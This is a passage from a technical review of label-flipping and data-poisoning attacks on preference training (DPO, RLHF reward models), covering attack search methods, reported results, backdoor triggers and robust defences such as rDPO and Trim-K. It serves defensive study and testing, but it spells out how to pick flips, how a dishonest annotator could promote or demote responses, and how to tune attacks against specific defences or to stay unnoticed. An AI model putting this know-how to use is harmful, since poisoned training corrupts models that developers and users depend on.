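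Yang and colleagues also prove two certificates, conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can bring the gradient at the target within $\varepsilon$ of zero, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the pushes $\beta v_i$, and $B$ the length of the longest push. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two pushes. An attack is impossible if either

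$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon>\sqrt K\,\lVert V\rVert_2\qquad\text{or}\qquad(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The spectral norm $\lVert V\rVert_2$ is the most $V$ can stretch a vector, and it is large when many pushes share a direction. The coherence condition covers the range from pushes that cancel to pushes that add up. For 100 flips with pushes of length 1, the sum has length at most 10 if all the pushes are at right angles ($\mu=0$), but the limit rises to 100 if any two are parallel ($\mu=1$).

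Real data are close to the worst case. In a random sample of 401 Stanford comparisons, the coherence $\mu$ was 0.81, which gives a limit of 90 for 100 flips, only slightly better than the limit from adding the lengths. A single repeated pair of answers raises $\mu$ to 1.

A sharper test follows from the same geometry and takes one inner product per comparison. It computes the component of each comparison's push in the direction of $-g^\dagger$, then adds up the $K$ largest positive values. If the total is below $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon$, no set of $K$ flips can succeed. This test rules out every attack that the length bound or either certificate rules out, because all three overestimate the same total.

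A developer usually has only the recorded labels, some of which may already be flipped. The test still works on them, because reversing a flip is also a flip. If the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels, the test shows which models the honest labels could not have produced. Suppose A has 4 recorded wins out of 20 against B, and the developer is confident that nobody could have flipped more than 5 labels. A had at most 9 honest wins, so B also led in the honest labels. If an attacker could have flipped 12, the developer can't tell which of the two led.

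Passing such a test protects against only one target policy, and an attacker who can't reach it may settle for another nearby. Failing the test doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the pushes may be long enough in total even if no subset of them adds up to the right vector.

### Finding the flips

Deciding whether some set of flips comes within a given distance of a target is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Yang and colleagues state this hardness result without a proof, but the case of a single feature shows why it holds. The attacker then has to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

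This is little comfort to a defender. NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, and an attacker can use an approximate answer for one particular dataset. Yang and colleagues give two methods for finding one:

- The lattice method looks for whole-number combinations of pushes that come close to $-g^\dagger$. It adds a cost for every flip, which discourages both long lists of flips and combinations that use one comparison several times. It becomes expensive quickly as the dataset grows.
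- The greedy method repeatedly takes the comparison whose push lines up best with the part of $-g^\dagger$ that remains, and subtracts that push before choosing the next.

Both methods recovered a planted attack of 7 flips among 50 Stanford comparisons. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy one about 1/7,000 of a second. But the researchers had picked the 7 flips first and then defined the target as the result of those flips, so a perfect attack was guaranteed to exist. The test shows that the methods can find a hidden attack, but not that an attacker could reach the policy they want.

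The greedy method's guarantee is also narrow, since it requires low coherence and covered an attack of only one flip on the random sample of 401 comparisons. The method often does well outside its guarantee. On an artificial dataset of 200 comparisons with low coherence, the guarantee covered at most 3 flips, but the share of correctly identified flips declined only gradually beyond that.

### What 5% of the labels can achieve

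The October paper contains a more realistic test, because the researchers chose the target without knowing whether any set of flips could reach it. They used 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets: Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and UltraFeedback. The reference model had no preference between responses, and the target reversed every preference the clean model had learned, at equal strength. They then ran the greedy method and stopped it at four budgets.

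The relative residual is the length of the uncancelled part of the target gradient divided by the length of the whole gradient. The divergence compares the clean and attacked DPO policies on held-out pairs. It covers only two responses per prompt, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures for 100 candidates. All values are averages over three runs.

| Labels flipped | Residual, Stanford | Residual, Anthropic | Residual, UltraFeedback | Divergence, Stanford | Divergence, Anthropic | Divergence, UltraFeedback |
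|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.071 |

With 5% of the comparisons flipped, the attack missed about two thirds of its target gradient, and with 10% flipped it missed about half, so this attacker had to flip a large part of the dataset to steer a whole policy to its opposite. Later flips also helped less, because the greedy method uses the most helpful comparisons first. The first 300 flips reduced the missed portion by about a third of the gradient, while the 600 flips between 20% and 30% reduced it by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

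An attack that misses its target can still do harm. If the clean policy is evenly split between two responses, a divergence of 0.015 corresponds to one response's probability falling from 50% to about 41%, and a divergence of 0.110 corresponds to it falling to about 28%. A developer who needs the model to stay close to its clean version might not accept even the smaller shift.

The residuals also reflect one search method, not the best possible attack. The greedy rule ranks comparisons by the size of their alignment, ignoring its sign, so it can select a push that points away from the target. The flips at 5% were also the first flips of an attack on a distant target. Someone with only 300 flips could aim at a policy closer to the clean one, where the gradient is smaller, and cancel more of it.

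Looking at isolated pairs helps explain why 30% was nearly enough to reverse everything. By the formula $m(p-q)$, turning a 65–35 majority into a 35–65 one takes 30% of the labels, while reversing an 80–20 majority takes 60%. Datasets with strong agreement are therefore harder to reverse as a whole, at least for an attacker who can change only labels.

All these figures come from log-linear policies on fixed text features. Yang and colleagues also tried a small neural policy with eight hidden units, where the pushes change during training. They computed the pushes at the target and ran the same search. With 30% of the labels flipped, the average residual was 0.097, and the attack clearly moved the trained policy, with a divergence of 0.213 over 100 candidates. The attack therefore does not require a constant push, but results from such a small network are little evidence about full fine-tuning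 of a language model.

### One rarely compared response

A narrow goal can require far fewer flips. For isolated pairs, the total number of flips is the sum of $m|p-q|$ over the pairs the attacker wants to change. Moving every pair by 30 percentage points requires flipping 30% of all labels, however large the dataset is, but moving a single pair with 20 comparisons by the same amount takes only 6 flips, or 0.06% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons.

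The same contrast appears when comparisons share features. For a target close to the clean model, $g^\dagger$ is roughly the distance to the target multiplied by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each comparison whose responses differ in that direction adds to the curvature, so if there are few such comparisons, the loss is nearly flat there, $g^\dagger$ is small, and a few flips can cancel it.

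An attacker who only wants to change a ranking also has more freedom than one who wants to steer a whole policy. The second attacker's pushes must match $g^\dagger$ in every feature, while the first can settle for any of the many policies that rank B above A.

How far this carries over to real models depends on whether the model can score the response separately from others. Suppose A appears in only 20 comparisons, but its only features are length and politeness, which thousands of other comparisons also involve. Those comparisons then constrain A's score, and the attacker has to outweigh them or accept a visible change in how the model scores other responses. If the features include something specific to A, such as a product name, the other comparisons constrain its score much less. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many flips it takes to demote one rarely compared response, so the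 small numbers here rest on the calculation for isolated pairs.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

Some attackers can't change existing labels but can add new comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies this case for DPO and RLHF. The attacker knows the dataset and the training method, and can write a pair of responses with any desired feature difference. The attack adds many copies of a single comparison designed to pull the model towards the target.

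For DPO they prove that a certain number of added comparisons is enough, and that this number grows linearly with the size of the existing dataset. Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that the attacker needs linearly many. The theorem itself gives only an upper bound, so it leaves open whether a cleverer attack could manage with fewer. Nika and colleagues do have a lower bound, which for a small tolerance is about

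$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-n,$$

where $n$ is the number of existing comparisons. It falls as the dataset grows. With $\lambda=1$ and a target 10 units from the reference model, it is already below zero, and so says nothing, once the dataset has 360 comparisons.

The reasoning for flips also gives a lower bound on additions. An added comparison, like a flip, contributes at most $2\beta$ to the gradient at the target, so the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ additions to hit the target exactly, the same bound as for flips. For a fixed mix of comparisons, $g^\dagger$ grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so linear growth in additions is necessary as well as sufficient for a fixed target away from the clean model. The required number of flips grows in the same way, so the linear result alone doesn't show that adding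 comparisons is harder than flipping them.

Adding a win for B moves the model less than flipping a comparison does. In the example, 12 flips reduce A's share from 80% to 20%. An attacker who can only add wins for B needs 60 of them to get the same result, which leaves A with 16 wins out of 80. At that target, the model gives B an 80% chance of winning, so each added win contributes $0.2\,\beta v$, a fifth of what a flip contributes. To reach a tie, the attacker needs 12 added wins or 6 flips.

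Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF does. This conclusion relies on their lower bound for DPO, which is informative only when it is positive. For 10,000 comparisons and $\lambda=1$, that requires a target more than 53 units from the reference model. They argue that targets in practice are often very different from the reference.

Adding comparisons does let an attacker target more features than flipping labels does. Flips can only use the feature differences already in the dataset, so if no recorded pair differs in some feature, no number of flips can teach the model a preference about it. An attacker who writes new responses can create the missing pair.

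## Test the defence with chosen flips as well as random ones

The estimates so far rest on log-linear policies and on arithmetic for isolated pairs. A full language model may be easier or harder to change with flipped labels, and the effect of adding a defence is also unknown. A developer can test both by flipping some labels, training on the result and measuring what changed. The papers on Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO tested only random flips. Researchers who chose which labels to flip often got very different results.

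### Making the worst response win

Wu and colleagues attacked reward models in four domains. In each, they trained a reward model on clean comparisons and used it to pick the hardest target, which was the lowest-scoring outcome for a promotion attack and the highest-scoring one for a demotion attack. They then flipped labels up to a budget, retrained the model, and counted how many alternatives the target now beat or lost to. A promotion success of 100% means the outcome that originally scored lowest now scores at least as high as every alternative.

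They used two kinds of attack. The gradient attack estimates how a small change in each label would alter the target's reward after retraining, then flips the labels with the largest estimated effect. The attacker doesn't know the random starting point of training, so it averages the estimates over many starting points. The calculation requires inverting the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which takes too much computation for large networks.

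The distance attack is much simpler. To promote a response, the attacker flips comparisons in which a very similar response was rejected, so that the similar response is labelled as preferred. To demote a response, the attacker flips comparisons in which a very similar response was preferred. Similarity can be measured by the distance between the raw inputs, the distance between a model's internal representations of them, or the difference in reward. The raw-input version requires no access to the model, so a dishonest annotator could carry it out.

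The table gives the success of the best promotion attack. The robots are simulated. Their reward models compare short recordings of movement, while the Atari models compare recordings of game images.

| Reward model | Success at each share of flipped labels |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, harmlessness of answers | 100% at 0.3% |
| Amazon product reviews, neural network | 60–70% at 1%, 100% at 5% |
| Amazon product reviews, linear model | 100% at 10% |
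| Hopper robot | over 60% at 5%, about 90% at 10% |
| Reacher and Walker2D robots | just over 50% at 10% |
| Atari games | nearly 50% at 5% |

The language model's safety data has about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. Demotion also succeeded completely at that budget. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and responses, so many responses are identical or nearly identical. Each flip on a near-copy of the target pushes the reward model in almost the same direction, so the effects add up.

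The percentage of labels flipped was low partly because the safety dataset is large and most of it has no bearing on the target. The number flipped was not unusually small compared with the other experiments, where 5% of Hopper's 1,250 comparisons is about 63 labels and 1% of the 4,500 Amazon comparisons is 45. The result also comes from a single run, because training was expensive, while the other experiments had five.

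Wu and colleagues then used poisoned reward models for reinforcement learning. They picked a target response at random. Without an attack, the policy chose this response less than 1% of the time. It chose it 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped. The attack therefore affected the policy as well as the reward model, at least when 1% or more of the labels were flipped. They did not report the policy's behaviour at 0.3%.

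In the robot tasks, demotion was usually easier than promotion. In Hopper, a distance attack with a 1% budget was almost completely successful. Test accuracy fell only slightly in all four domains, especially at budgets of 5% or less. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than 10% need not raise suspicion, because people disagree about preferences.

No single attack was best everywhere. Gradient attacks did best at promotion on the robots, distance attacks did best on the Amazon neural network, and the two were about equal at promotion in Atari. The version of the gradient attack that starts from a pretrained network had almost no success on the robots, so a developer who had tried only that version would have concluded that the reward models were safe. On the linear Amazon model, however, it beat the version that averages over random starting points.

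Limiting what attackers knew didn't protect the robots' reward models much either. Attackers who didn't know the network's architecture did about as well as those who did, and their success fell slowly as they saw less of the data.

### Four defences against the same attacks

Wu and colleagues tested four defences that other researchers had developed for classifiers. Spectral filtering finds the direction in which the comparisons vary most and removes those furthest along it in either direction. High-loss removal trains a model once, removes the comparisons it fits worst, and trains again. Meta-Sift trains repeatedly to identify a clean subset of the data. ALIBI, which comes from research on privacy, adds random noise to the labels and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original labels.

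| Defence | LLaMA-7B, 0.3% flipped | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral filtering | No significant effect | Little effect |
| High-loss removal | No significant effect | Little effect on most robots and on Amazon data; close to ALIBI in Atari |
| Meta-Sift | Too expensive to run | Not consistently effective |
| ALIBI | No significant effect | Helped on two of three robots, somewhat in Atari, and most on Amazon data |

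ALIBI's best result was on Amazon data with 10% of the labels flipped, where it reduced promotion success from 100% to about 60%, and demotion success to about 40%. But a promotion success of 60% means that the product with the lowest clean reward still beats 60% of the alternatives, so the attacker has moved it from last place to the upper half. In the language model experiment, ALIBI had no effect, even though the attacker flipped a much smaller share of the labels.

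High-loss removal probably failed because of masking, which leaves the honest labels around the target with higher loss than the flipped ones. Spectral filtering can miss flipped comparisons because they need not be extreme in any direction.

These tests favoured the defences in two ways. High-loss removal discarded 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, but a real developer would have to guess how many were flipped. Wu and colleagues also chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, then used them unchanged against the defences. An attacker who knew that the developer used ALIBI might have done better than 60%.

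### A fair comparison needs random flips

A high success rate with few flips suggests that the choice of flips matters, but measuring how much requires a run with random flips at the same rate. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared chosen flips with a partly random selection. The attacker wanted a LLaMA-7B model trained with RLHF to write longer answers, which cost more when a service charges by length, without becoming noticeably less safe. This goal affects answers on every topic, whereas the attacks by Wu and colleagues promoted or demoted particular responses.

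To choose which comparisons to flip, they first kept only those where the preferred response was shorter, since flipping these rewards length. From these they took the comparisons whose two responses a clean reward model scored similarly for safety, which made up 25% of the dataset. They then flipped those with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the data.

| Labels | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Mean length in tokens | Reward model's accuracy on safety | Harmful answers |
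|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 63.1 | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, partly random | 57.1% | 73.5 | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, chosen | 73.1% | 85.6 | 69.0% | 9.9% |

Wang and colleagues drew the middle row's flips at random only after the first step, so every flip favoured length and the row is not a true random baseline. Flips drawn from the whole dataset would partly cancel, because some would reward the shorter response. The clean reward model preferred the longer response in 42% of test pairs, so if the labels are similar, about 42% of random flips would have pushed towards shorter answers. The table therefore probably understates the advantage of choosing flips.

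It also shows how a test can miss an attack by measuring the wrong thing. The partly random flips made the model more harmful than the chosen ones did, so a developer who checked only for harmful answers would have worried more about the wrong dataset. The reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide, because it barely changed in the middle row even though the share of harmful answers nearly doubled after reinforcement learning.

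Without the second step, the attack was stronger, with 82.4% of answers longer, but it was also easier to notice, because 16.7% were harmful. An attacker can therefore accept a weaker effect to make the attack harder to notice. A similar attack that flipped 5% of labels made exclamation marks appear in 76% of the model's responses, compared with 1.7% for the clean model.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss. This reduced the share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3%, but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. The removed comparisons evidently included some that help make the model safer.

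### Existing robust versions of DPO under three kinds of flips

Yang and colleagues tested four methods from the audit table against chosen flips, using the 160,000 Stanford comparisons and the three selections of 48,000 flips described earlier. They measured how far each method's policy ended up from $\pi^\star$, the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels.

For each of 5,000 held-out prompts, they made a list of 100 candidate responses, consisting of the two responses from the recorded comparison and 98 drawn at random from the training data. They then averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the prompts:

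$$D(\theta)=\frac{1}{5000}\sum_x\sum_{j=1}^{100}\pi^\star(j\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi^\star(j\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when each candidate has the same probability under both policies. It measures how far a policy is from the clean DPO policy and does not directly measure answer quality, so a method designed to learn a different policy gets a positive score even when trained on clean data.

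| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Longest feature differences | Aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | **0.010** | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | **0.101** | **0.103** |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The figures for random flips are averages over ten draws, and bold type marks the lowest divergence in each column with flips. rDPO was the best method against random flips, with a quarter of DPO's divergence, and the worst against chosen flips, with almost four times DPO's. It used the true flip rate of 30% in both cases. At that rate, its correction multiplies the strength of each chosen flip by 2.5.

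The correction in rDPO and Dr. DPO overshot in parameter space. Both methods ended between 54 and 58 units from the clean model, further away than the attacker's target at 40.3, while DPO ended 30.7 units away. Yang and colleagues had placed the target so that the reference model lay exactly halfway between it and the clean model, about 20 units from each. A developer who skipped preference training and kept the reference model would therefore have ended up closer to the clean model than with any of the three methods.

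Dr. DPO's poor score under random flips is surprising, because the paper that introduced it reported better results than DPO's. That paper's experiments used a language model and counted correctly ranked pairs, while this test used a log-linear policy and compared probabilities. A policy can rank most pairs correctly even when its probabilities are far from the clean policy's. Yang and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's poor score under aimed flips to what amounts to masking.

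WDPO and KLDPO are already at least 0.09 from the clean DPO policy with no labels flipped. Their scores hardly change from one column to the next, but that alone doesn't show robustness, because a method that ignored the labels completely would have the same score in every column.

WDPO's row probably reflects its penalty, which in this log-linear setting grows with the squared distance from the reference model and so discourages learning from any labels, clean or flipped. Yang and colleagues also ran DPO with a simple quadratic penalty on distance from the reference model. Its divergence was 0.069 on clean labels, 0.087 with random flips, 0.109 when the comparisons with the longest feature differences were flipped, and 0.130 with aimed flips. The simple penalty thus provides much of the same protection against aimed flips and does somewhat less harm on clean data.

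Whether to accept that drawback depends on how likely an attack is. If a developer cares only about expected divergence, and the data is either clean or subject to this aimed attack, WDPO is a better choice than DPO only when the probability of attack is above 34%. The attack's 30% rate is also unusually high. Yang and colleagues call it a severe stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of real attacks. In their smaller experiment on Stanford data, with aimed flips on 5% of the labels, adding the quadratic penalty doubled DPO's divergence from 0.015 to 0.030.

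rDPO's results in the clean column are better than a developer should expect in practice, because Yang and colleagues set its flip rate to zero for clean data, which turns it into ordinary DPO. A developer who doesn't know whether an attack has happened would have to use the same rate in both cases, and an unnecessary correction made rDPO much less accurate in simulations by Luo and colleagues.

The table is limited as a ranking of methods because it covers one log-linear model with fixed text features, one setting for each method and one aimed attack. That attack was built to mislead ordinary DPO, so WDPO's score of 0.103 isn't its worst case. The table better supports the finding that performance against random flips did not predict performance against chosen ones.

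### What happens in language models

Researchers have tested a wider range of preference attacks on language models, though many of these do more than flip labels. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they rewrote preferred responses to mention a name such as Tesla and added a fixed phrase to the prompt as a trigger. In the other, they added the trigger and swapped the two responses, choosing pairs that were similar in overall quality but differed in one respect, such as helpfulness. The second attack is close to chosen flips, but the model can still behave normally when the trigger is absent.

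Vulnerability varied widely between models. With 3% of the data poisoned, the first attack raised the share of responses mentioning the chosen name by an average of 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how today's much larger models would respond.

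Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly linearly with the share of poisoned data. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, their fitted line implies that each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the rate by about four. Testing only a single small share of poisoned data could therefore show almost no effect and lead us to underestimate a slightly larger attack.

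Fu and colleagues also compared training methods on Llama-2-7B, using the attack that swaps responses. They measured the attack's success by how much a reward model's score dropped when the trigger was present. The average drop was 30.0 points for DPO and 28.6 for rDPO. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, had the smallest drop, at 22.7. They describe rDPO as more vulnerable to the attack, but their figures show this only for helpfulness, and by just half a point.

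rDPO gave almost no protection in a language model, but it didn't make matters far worse, as it had in the log-linear test. The trigger may explain the difference. Only poisoned comparisons contain it, so no honest labels oppose them and DPO already learns the trigger easily, which leaves rDPO's correction little to amplify. Flipping labels without adding a trigger, on a subject that also has honest comparisons, might produce results closer to the log-linear test, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

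One defence that worked well for Fu and colleagues was using an existing filter to keep only the 10% of comparisons with the highest scores for following instructions. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the attack's effect on helpfulness from 48.0 points to 8.4. However, the filter discards 90% of the training data, and their attacker had not tried to get past it. A safety filter on the model's answers made almost no difference, probably because unhelpful answers aren't unsafe.

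*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar experiment with DPO, in which 10% of the comparisons taught the model to express a negative view of AI when the subject came up. The attack worked on new prompts, but the models' average benchmark score improved over their starting point, so a developer who looked only at the average would have thought the training had succeeded. The models' learned preference for the poisoned responses carried over only partly to the text they generated.

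### A test protocol

A useful test compares ordinary DPO with the defence on the same four versions of the labels.

| Version | Labels | What to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | As recorded | What the defence costs when nobody attacks |
| Random flips | $K$ labels drawn uniformly from the whole dataset, in several draws | How much damage any $K$ errors would do |
| Chosen flips | $K$ labels selected by several different attacks | How much the attacker gains by choosing |
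| Informed attack | $K$ labels selected to defeat this particular defence | Whether the defence still works once the attacker knows about it |

The defence should use the same settings in every run. If the developer plans to run rDPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the clean control should also use $\varepsilon=0.1$. A row for the untrained reference model is also useful, because it shows the score of a method that learns nothing from the labels.

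The recorded labels serve as the clean control, although some of them may already be wrong. If a real attacker has flipped some, the control is poisoned too, and the test shows only how the defence copes with further flips. Simulated preferences, or comparisons whose answers a program can check, avoid this problem but may not resemble the data that matter.

The attacker's budget should be based on how the comparisons are collected. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a dataset has about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of the data. It is worth testing several budgets below and above such an estimate and reporting the smallest one at which the attack succeeds, because that figure is easier to compare with a threat model than a success rate at a single budget.

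Different goals call for different attacks. A distance attack takes little compute and can promote or demote one response. The developer can adapt the selection method by Wang and colleagues to other broad traits, such as flattery, and use the greedy search by Yang and colleagues to steer a whole policy. The developer should fix several targets before seeing any results, including a few chosen at random, since a single target may be unusually easy or hard.

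To build an informed attack, the tester runs the search on the defence's own loss. For log-linear rDPO, this takes only a small change to the condition for reaching a target. With $g^\dagger$ again the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target, and leaving out the penalty term, the flips must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in S}\beta v_i=\varepsilon\,\beta\sum_{i=1}^n v_i-(1-2\varepsilon)\,g^\dagger.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the condition for DPO. In the example where A won 16 of 20 comparisons with B, an attacker needed 12 flips under DPO to lower A's chance of winning to 20%. Under rDPO, the formula gives 10.8 flips at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 9.6 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, which round up to 11 and 10. An attacker who knows about the correction can therefore achieve the same result with fewer flips.

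Other defences should each be tested with an attack designed with knowledge of how they work. If the defence removes high-loss comparisons, the attacker can concentrate the flips until they outnumber the honest labels on the target. FA-DPO should be tested with flips chosen by subject from comparisons with ordinary lengths. If a filter keeps only 10% of the data, the attacker can flip only comparisons that are likely to pass it.

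The developer should report the model's agreement with honest labels on the targeted comparisons separately from its average agreement. Suppose the attack on A and B succeeds, and comparisons of A and B make up 20 of the 1,000 in a held-out set. Agreement falls from 80% to 20% on those 20 comparisons (from 16 labels to 4), but by only 1.2 percentage points overall. With average agreement of about 70%, the sampling error of the overall figure is 1.4 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. The developer therefore needs a dedicated test set for each target.

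For a language model, the final measurement should use text that the trained model generates. Reward-model accuracy did not predict harmful answers in *RLHFPoison*, and learned preferences only partly determined what the models wrote in the BenchDoor experiment.

A successful attack proves that the defence can fail at that budget, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defence holds, because there are about $2\times10^{27}$ ways to choose 12 labels out of 1,000 and a test tries only a few of them.

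## Choose a defence whose guarantee covers chosen flips

A few methods assume an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt. They limit how far any small group of records can move the model, most of them without trying to distinguish false labels from honest ones. This protection has a downside even when nobody attacks, and the developer usually has to assume beforehand a maximum number of comparisons that the attacker can corrupt.

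### Remove the comparisons whose flips would matter most

Yang and colleagues (October 2026) propose two versions of DPO that they believe are the first designed for this attacker. Both give each comparison an impact score, $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, which is the size of the push that a flip would exert. A flip doesn't change the length of $v_i$, so a developer can calculate the right scores from a poisoned dataset if the attacker changed only labels.

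Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and trains ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one ranked $r$ among the top $K$ a weight of $\exp(-(K+1-r)/\tau)$. In the main experiment, with $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the highest-scoring comparison had a weight of 0.09, and the weights rose to almost 1 at the cutoff.

For log-linear policies, they compare the gradient of Trim-K on poisoned data with the gradient of DPO on the full honest data. Whichever $K$ labels the attacker flips, the two differ by at most

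$$\frac{K}{N}\,\big\lVert\bar g_{\text{kept}}-\bar g_{\text{removed}}\big\rVert+\frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta_K,$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta_K$ is the highest score among those kept, and $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient of each group (at whichever parameters in the training region make the difference largest). The first term is the bias of the defence, the error that trimming would cause if every label were honest. The second term is the attack that survives, and it reaches its maximum when all $K$ flips fall on kept comparisons and push in the same direction.

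Undefended DPO also has a bound that covers every set of $K$ flips. The flips can shift its gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. A defence's guarantee is therefore of little use unless its bound is smaller than this.

Trimming reduces the worst-case gradient error when a few comparisons have much more impact than the rest. Suppose $\beta=1$, $K=50$, and 50 of 1,000 comparisons have a feature difference of length 2 while the others have length 0.2, all in the same direction. Fifty flips can shift DPO's gradient by 0.1. Under Trim-K, the bias at the start of training is 0.045 and the flips that survive trimming add 0.011, for a total of 0.056. If all the feature differences had length 1 instead, 50 flips could shift the gradient by 0.05 without trimming and by 0.053 with it.

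Yang and colleagues also give a version of the bound that a developer can compute from the scores alone. This version assumes the worst-case bias, so it always exceeds the limit for undefended DPO. They do not present the theorem as a ranking of methods.

The theorem bounds the change in the trained parameters by dividing its gradient bound by the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss, which makes the guarantee very weak for narrow targets. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 comparisons are between A and B, and the attacker flips 12 of them. If every feature difference has length 1, the score-only bound on the gradient is 0.036, but the curvature in the direction that separates A from B is at most about 0.005. The theorem's limit on the change in the log-odds of A beating B is therefore at least 7, which is loose enough to let the probability fall from 80% to below 1%.

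Trimming could not restore A's lead. All 20 comparisons have the same score regardless of their labels, so Trim-K removes A's wins and B's wins indiscriminately. If the budget were large enough to remove all 20, the model would keep the reference model's preference between A and B.

### Scores under three kinds of flips

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on the same 160,000 Stanford comparisons, again with 30% of the labels flipped. The table gives each method's divergence from the clean DPO policy. The penalty is the quadratic one on distance from the reference model.

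| Method | Random flips | Longest feature differences | Aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K got its best score, 0.018, on a test it was almost certain to pass, because the attacker flipped the 48,000 comparisons with the highest scores and Trim-K removed exactly those. The 0.018 therefore reflects only the effect of training without them.

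Against the aimed flips, Trim-K did worse than no defence. It removed only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped comparisons (42%), along with 27,768 honest ones. This lowered the share of flipped labels in the training data from 30% to just under 25%, but it also removed many of the honest comparisons that would have counteracted them. An attacker who expected Trim-K instead of ordinary DPO could work out the cutoff from the text of the comparisons and place every flip below it.

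The penalty accounts for most of the improvement against targeted flips, and trimming gives only a further 9% reduction. WDPO and KLDPO scored slightly lower still in this test.

To check whether the impact score matters, Yang and colleagues also removed the same number of comparisons at random, with the same penalty. Random removal gave a divergence 0.009 higher than Trim-K's against aimed flips and 0.028 higher against flips on the longest feature differences. With random flips or clean labels, random removal gave the lower divergence. The model learns most from high-impact comparisons, so a developer who removes them gains protection against an attacker but gets a worse model if there is no attacker.

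The penalty isn't worth using against small attacks. When the aimed attack flipped 5% of 6,000 labels, every version with the penalty ended further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did, on all three datasets. On Anthropic's data, the distances were 0.039 with the penalty and 0.015 without it. At 20% and 30%, the versions with the penalty ended closer than undefended DPO on all three datasets.

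A small neural policy gave similar results at 30%. Divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered that last figure to 0.106. Trim-K alone was again worse than DPO, at 0.297. The theorem does not extend to such policies, because the pushes change during training.

### When the developer guesses K wrong

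The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels, but setting $K$ above the number of flips makes the developer lose honest data without any benefit. On clean Stanford labels, a budget of 48,000 gave a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

Yang and colleagues also fixed an aimed attack on 20% of the labels and varied the budget that the defender assumed. On the Stanford data, Trim-K's distance from the clean policy rose steadily from 0.074 to 0.089 as the assumed budget rose from 0 to 32%. With the penalty, the distance fell slightly, from 0.039 to 0.036. The model was therefore not closest to the clean policy when the assumed budget matched the actual 20%.

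This makes $K$ hard to tune. The researchers chose it by measuring each model's distance from the clean policy on held-out pairs, which no real developer could do. Even so, the procedure selected no trimming in 16 of 18 runs without the penalty, and only 15 of the 36 budgets selected across all versions were as large as the real attack. A developer has to derive $K$ from the threat model, by counting how many labels each potential attacker could change.

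### Fit only the labels that agree with one another

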